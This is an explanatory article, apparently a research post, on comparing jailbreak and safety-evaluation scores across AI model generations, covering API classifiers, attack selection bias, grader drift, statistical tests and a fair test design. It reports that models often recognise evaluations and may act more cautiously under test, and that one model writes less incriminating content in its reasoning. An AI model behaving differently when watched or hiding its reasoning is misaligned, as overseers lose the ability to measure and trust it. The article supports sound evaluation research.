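Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which helps, but doesn't show how the model would have responded to the blocked requests. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests. The API blocks 60, the model refuses 30 of the other 40, and ten succeed. The model refused 75% of the requests that reached it, but its refusal rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how it would have responded to the 60 that were blocked. Those 60 were probably the most obviously harmful, so the 75% rate can't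 be assumed to apply to them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that reliably obtains help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Cost is a useful measure because, unlike the success rate of a single attempt, it reflects an attacker's persistence. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the refusals trained into a model from that of the classifiers in front of it, so the gap is too wide to be noise but could come mostly from the classifiers.

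Anyone can run successive open-weight models without their developers' filters. Defects can also persist between generations of these models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept a publicly known weakness of its predecessor.

### What outsiders cannot switch off

Conley and Chang say that they measured "base-model behavior", and they added no filters or system prompts of their own. But outsiders who call a closed model through the API see only what the developer's servers return. If those servers run a classifier, testers can't turn it off and may not be told when it blocks something. A block can look like an ordinary refusal, an error or a reply that stops early. Outside testers therefore can't be sure that their test of a closed model is a model-only evaluation unless the developer helps.

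Outsiders testing a closed model through its API can show that it is easy to jailbreak, but not that its training makes it hard to jailbreak. A filter that only blocks can't raise the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, so the rate they measure is a minimum for the model alone, apart from grading mistakes. Cisco's multiturn attacks succeeded 73% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, so the model itself must have been weak against them. They succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, which may be because of its training or because a filter stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked.

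When outside testers compare model generations, a fall in the jailbreak success rate is ambiguous, because a better classifier could explain it. A rise is worth knowing about either way, because it means the developer trained a less robust model or loosened its filters.

Outside testers can lack access to more than a model's filters. Bowman and colleagues had to leave out evaluations that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, because OpenAI's API did not provide it. That reasoning can show whether a model recognised an attack or merely misunderstood the request. They also had to omit o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it didn't work with the version of the API that their tools supported. Outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so a public set of attacks may be in one generation's training data but not in the previous one's.

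In the 2025 exchange, each company relaxed filters for a direct competitor, which shows that developers can remove part of this obstacle when they want to. The tests were also fairly simple to run. A developer could go further and give trusted testers both the classifier's verdict and the model's unfiltered reply, but it would need to restrict this access carefully because some of the replies would be harmful.

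## When a change in score is not a change in robustness

A newer model can score higher than an older one even though attackers would find both equally hard to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this by treating a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a stated definition of success, population of goals and set of conditions. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability accurately. The researchers liken the usual mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that a large sample would not correct.

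### Attacks chosen because they beat the older model

Suppose two models each resist 80% of a pool of 1,000 attacks, and whether an attack beats one model is independent of whether it beats the other. Each model fails on 200 attacks, and about 40 attacks beat both. If a tester builds a test set from the 200 attacks that beat the older model, the older model scores 0% on it and the newer one scores about 80%. The models are equally robust, so the 80-point gap comes entirely from how the tester chose the attacks.

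A real improvement would barely show in such a test. If only 100 of the 1,000 attacks beat the newer model, about 20 of them would be in the set and its score would be 90%. Halving the newer model's weaknesses adds only ten points to a gap that was already 80. The bias is smaller if the two models share most of their weaknesses, as successive models from one company may. With 120 shared attacks instead of 40, the newer model would score 40% instead of 80%.

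Random variation in a model's replies adds to the problem. In the extreme case, every attack has the same 20% chance of success on each attempt. The 200 attacks that worked once would then work only about 40 times on a second run, so the share of attacks the older model resists would rise from 0% to 80% even though the model had not changed. Rerunning the older model removes this part of the bias, but not the part that comes from its lasting weaknesses.

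OpenAI's static test for GPT-6 Astra has some of this bias, because attacker models wrote its prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept only the prompts that worked, so the bias may be milder than in the example. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the prompts are direct attacks on the older models and transfer attacks on Astra, because the attackers worked on the older models or close relatives of them. Direct and transfer attacks succeed at different rates even against equally robust models.

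The held-out attacker that wrote half of the prompts tests whether Astra's training generalises, but it doesn't remove this bias. If it also developed its prompts against earlier models, those prompts still target the earlier models' weaknesses. In the example above, neither model had trained on any of the 1,000 attacks, and the scores were still 0% and 80%. To remove the bias, the tester has to put the same effort into attacking the newer model.

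OpenAI's multiturn test is less vulnerable to bias because its attackers adapt to each model. Some bias may remain, because the attackers' strategies come from red-teaming exercises on models that existed at the time.

Selected prompts can mislead, although the direct evidence for this comes from ordinary use, not jailbreaks. The disallowed-content tests in OpenAI's system cards use real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked whether these tests had predicted what happened after release. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The tests got the direction right in seven of them, which is about what chance would give. Replaying a representative sample of recent conversations with the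 new model got it right in 12. The sample is small, but the selected prompts did badly even at telling whether a model had got better or worse, which is the easiest part of the task.

### Attacks that have aged

Attacks become less effective once developers know about them, because developers can train against similar attacks and test each new model on old jailbreaks until it resists them. OpenAI's prompt-injection scores show how much results on a familiar test can differ from results on a harder one. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, the Thinking versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 score 0.649, 0.971 and 0.998 on an established set of attacks. On stronger attacks in largely the same format, they score 0.423, 0.568 and 0.697. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell almost to zero on the established set but only about halved on the stronger attacks.

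The models did improve on both sets, so ageing makes real progress look larger than it was here. By September OpenAI had dropped both sets because recent models had saturated them.

An automated attacker can become outdated too. If a developer uses the same attacker model for several generations, the targets become more capable and the attacker doesn't, while real attackers move to newer tools. For example, last year's attacker might succeed on 20% of goals against the old model and 8% against the new one, while this year's attacker succeeds on 40% and 20%. The new model is more robust against either attacker. But last year's attacker succeeded 20% of the time against last year's model, and this year's attacker does the same against this year's model, so users are no safer. A fixed attacker measures how the model has changed, but measuring the current danger requires an up-to-date one.

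Safety training can also improve a model's jailbreak score by making it better at refusing plain harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety on plain requests and robustness under attack as related but separate properties, and it builds on an earlier version that tested each harmful request in plain and adversarial form. If an old model gives harmful help on 10% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones, and its successor does so on 2% and 22%, harmful answers have become rarer, but the disguise still adds 20 percentage points. Without results on the plain requests, a reader would credit the whole improvement to jailbreak resistance.

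### The same model with a different score

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, published 11 weeks apart, both include results for GPT-5.5 on difficult requests for disallowed content. OpenAI reports these results as exact numbers, so they show how a published score for one model can change, although they are not jailbreak scores. The table gives the share of replies that were not unsafe. The last row comes from a separate test with simulated users.

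| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking, both cards | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Gore ("violence" in April) | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
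| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Mental health conversations | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.820 | 0.991 |

On violent crime, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the four models in April, but by July it had fallen below all three of its predecessors. The comparison with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore depends on which month's score we use for GPT-5.5. Sol's failure rate of 6.6% is about three times GPT-5.5's April rate of 2.1%, but close to its July rate of 6.0%. In the mental health conversations, Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by either one point or 17, again depending on which score we use.

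GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same scores, to three decimal places, in OpenAI's April and July cards in every category that appears in both. That would be surprising if OpenAI had rerun the tests, since replies vary from run to run. OpenAI also states in the July card that it had merged its harassment test into its hate test. GPT-5.4 scored 0.790 on harassment and 0.943 on hate in the April card, so a merged score should fall between them, but the July card still lists 0.943 for hate.

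The most likely explanation is that OpenAI copied the older columns from earlier tables and reran only GPT-5.5, perhaps with a later version of the model, a revised grader or different prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain the changes beyond its general warning about comparing scores between cards. If this explanation is right, the July comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 may be sound, but the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 uses results from two different tests.

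OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, gives different scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant than the May card did, so OpenAI seems to have rerun its older models. On violent crime, GPT-5.3 Instant went from 0.925 to 0.901 and GPT-5.5 Instant from 0.934 to 0.913. Both fell by about two points, so the gap between them stayed at about one point. On sexual content, both rose by three points, which also left the gap unchanged. Rerunning every model lets this kind of drift cancel out of the comparison.

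A change of grader or prompts can remove a difference between models as well as shift their scores. In the hate category, GPT-5.3 Instant led by almost eight points in May, but both models scored 1.000 in August.

A single product name can also cover several models. The August card lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.913, 0.959 and 0.967 on violent crime. The two updates together raised the score by 0.054, while the change from GPT-5.3 Instant to the first GPT-5.5 Instant had raised it by about 0.01. GPT-5.6 Sol also has July and August versions, and OpenAI kept both in use in different products.

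A new generation can look better or worse depending on which version of the previous model it is compared with. On simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of Sol scored 0.901, a statistically significant decline from the 0.967 scored by the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, but higher than the 0.839 scored by the original version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI compares Sol with the June version, which is the right choice for users because Sol was replacing that version, but comparing launch versions would show an improvement.

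Policy changes matter most for borderline requests, and some tests contain many of them. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a large 2024 jailbreak study. OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. A developer could change a model's score on such a set by clarifying the policy, without retraining the model.

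A fixed grader applying a fixed policy may still judge two model generations inconsistently, because their replies differ in style. Nguyen and colleagues had several judge models rate the quality of answers to 150 questions in their original form and in sad, cheerful, angry and fearful versions. The ratings changed with the tone, by different amounts for different judges. They did not test jailbreak grading, and they caution that their results don't prove errors in attack success rates. The results are still a good reason to recheck the grader whenever a new model's writing style is noticeably different.

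### Settings that change along with the model

Reasoning effort can change a score by itself. Cisco's testers halved the multiturn attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast by switching reasoning on. For the July release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced curves that show how performance changes with effort. For the August update, it ran all its safety tests at the lowest effort available in the product, because most people use the model that way. Both choices are sensible, but anyone comparing July's Sol with August's may be comparing two levels of effort as well as two versions of the model.

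Testing two model generations at the same effort setting doesn't guarantee the same conditions, because "medium" effort may involve more reasoning in the new generation than in the old one. A developer that wants to know what its training achieved could compare the models across the full range of effort settings. To find out what users will experience, it should test each model at its default setting.

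System prompts cause the same difficulty, as Anthropic's results with and without the claude.ai prompt showed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments during deployment may explain some of this variation. The largest changes, however, tended to come with new models.

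A less obvious setting that can change the score is the randomness of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with randomness set very high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although with a different grader. Many of the requests were not very harmful, so neither figure is much evidence of danger. But a tester who raised the randomness between two generations and allowed many attempts could make robustness appear to collapse without inventing a new attack.

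### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, along with 5.12% of those the researchers had simulated by replaying real ones. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

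The six groups covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating on tasks, but none was a jailbreak test. GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A multiturn attacker that writes like an ordinary user would leave fewer of these clues, though an implausible story or an oddly persistent user might also be a clue.

The model could also recognise a test when asked, even if it had not thought about being tested during the conversation. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 26.8% of the scheming tests and 1.2% of the cheating tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It never mentioned this in the coding and mathematics tests, though it could identify almost all of them when asked.

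If one generation recognises tests more often than another, their scores can differ even when they are equally robust. Suppose two models both give harmful help in 20% of attacks when they don't suspect a test and in 5% when they do. If the older model suspects a test in 20% of conversations, its measured attack success rate is 17%. If the newer one does so in 60%, its measured rate is 11%. Real attacks would succeed 20% of the time against both. The bias could run the other way if a model reasoned that a test was harmless and complied more readily.

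OpenAI's jailbreak sections don't give the rates at which models recognized that they were being tested, so outsiders can't correct the scores for it. Reading the models' reasoning may also become a less reliable check. OpenAI reports that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If Astra mentioned tests less often than Sol, it might be noticing fewer of them or only writing about them less.

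Replaying real conversations largely avoids the clues, but it can't replace a jailbreak test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can detect behaviour that occurs as rarely as about once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer. The method also regenerates only one reply, so the simulated user can't adapt. Developers could still use the recognition measurement by mixing jailbreak transcripts with real conversations, asking a separate model to tell them apart, and publishing the result for each generation.

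### Differences that could be chance

Suppose a tester runs 200 scenarios on two models. Both models resist in 150 scenarios and both fail in 24. Only the newer one resists in 18, and only the older one in eight. The older model scores 79% and the newer one 84%.

McNemar's test, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 Instant's disallowed-content scores, ignores the 174 scenarios in which the models agree. If the models were equally robust, each of the other 26 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 26 tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often the split would be at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction:

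p = 2 × [C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + … + C(26, 8)] / 2<sup>26</sup> ≈ 0.08

Equally robust models would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in 13. The five-point improvement is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, although it may well be real. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to ten points. If the tester doubled the number of scenarios and got the same proportions, the p-value would fall below 0.01.

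Pairing the scenarios makes the test more sensitive. Treating the two sets of 200 results as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.20. A common approximation to McNemar's test gives a p-value just under 0.05 for the same data, so whether an analyst can report a significant improvement depends on which version of the test they use.

In a small category, a real change can fail to reach statistical significance. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.943. OpenAI did not count this fall as significant, but it did count a slightly smaller fall in sexual content. The published extremism scores are all consistent with a set of 53 prompts. If the set is that size, the model failed on three prompts that its predecessor had passed, and the exact test gives a p of 0.25. With fewer than six changed results, this test can't give a p below 0.05, even if every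 change is for the worse.

Testing many categories also creates false alarms. For its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol's deployment, OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Ten independent comparisons at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 65% of the time. That rate is acceptable for deciding what to investigate, but not for announcing that a model has become safer or less safe.

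It also helps to run the older model twice. If its result changes in 20 of the 200 scenarios between two identical runs, most of the 26 changes between generations could be ordinary variation.

None of these calculations corrects for a biased test. Of the 200 attacks chosen because they beat the older model, the newer model would do better on 160 and worse on none. The p-value would be almost zero even though the two models are equally robust.

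### Designing a fair comparison

A developer could avoid most of these problems with a fairly simple design:

- Freeze one version of each model, record its date, and fix the system prompt, randomness and reasoning effort.
- Run every model again in the same period, copying nothing from earlier tables.
- Build new attackers that no model has trained against, and give them the same practice and computing time on each model.
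- Allow the same attacker budget, with the same limits on turns and retries.
- Use one grader and one written policy for all models, and have people check a sample of passes and failures from each model separately.
- Publish the paired difference with its interval, along with scores for plain harmful requests and for over-refusal in long, harmless conversations.

Practicing equally on both models corrects the selection bias. In the earlier pool of 1,000 attacks, 200 beat each model and 40 beat both, so a tester who collects every successful attack against either model has a combined set of 360. Each model fails on 200 of these and resists the other 160, for a score of 44%. That score is useless as an estimate of either model's robustness, but the comparison between the models is now correct. If only 100 attacks beat the newer model and 20 beat both, the combined set would have 280 attacks,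 and the older model would fail exactly twice as often as the newer one.

The separate checks on the grader follow a recommendation from Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that researchers rarely report a grader's accuracy for each model. They also advise defining in advance what the score should measure. A developer could extend this to the analysis by naming its main comparison and attacker budget before seeing any results. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about their forecasts in advance and reported that the results did not support one of them. A jailbreak curve registered in the same way would be more convincing, because the developer could not choose the most flattering budget afterwards.

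This design compares models under identical conditions. A developer that also wants to know how the new product will fare at its default settings should report that separately.

### When a test has to change

Developers have good reasons to replace their tests, even when this breaks continuity with earlier scores. If two models each fail one scenario in 200, the test can't show which is more robust. OpenAI introduced its harder disallowed-content tests for this reason. Old attacks also leak into training data, and policies change for legitimate reasons. A developer should also fix a grader that marks permitted translations as violations.

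A developer that adopts a new test can still compare generations by running its older models on it, as OpenAI does when it plots several generations on one multiturn curve. This takes computing time and requires keeping the old weights. For a closed model, only the developer can do it. If the new test consists of attacks developed against the older models, rerunning them will reproduce the selection bias, so the attackers also need as much practice on the newest model as they had on the older ones.

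Another solution is a bridging set, a group of old scenarios that the developer keeps unchanged in the new test. Exam boards do something similar when they reuse a few questions to compare one year's candidates with another's. If an unchanged model's score on the bridging set changes between two editions of the test, the change must come from the grader, the settings or chance.

A developer that saves its conversations can also measure how much of a change in score comes from a new grader by using that grader on the old replies, without running the old model again. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards because they didn't keep detailed enough records.

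A bridging set becomes less useful over time, as any test does. The developer has to keep it out of training, include some scenarios that current models still fail, and replace only part of it at a time so that each edition shares scenarios with the one before.
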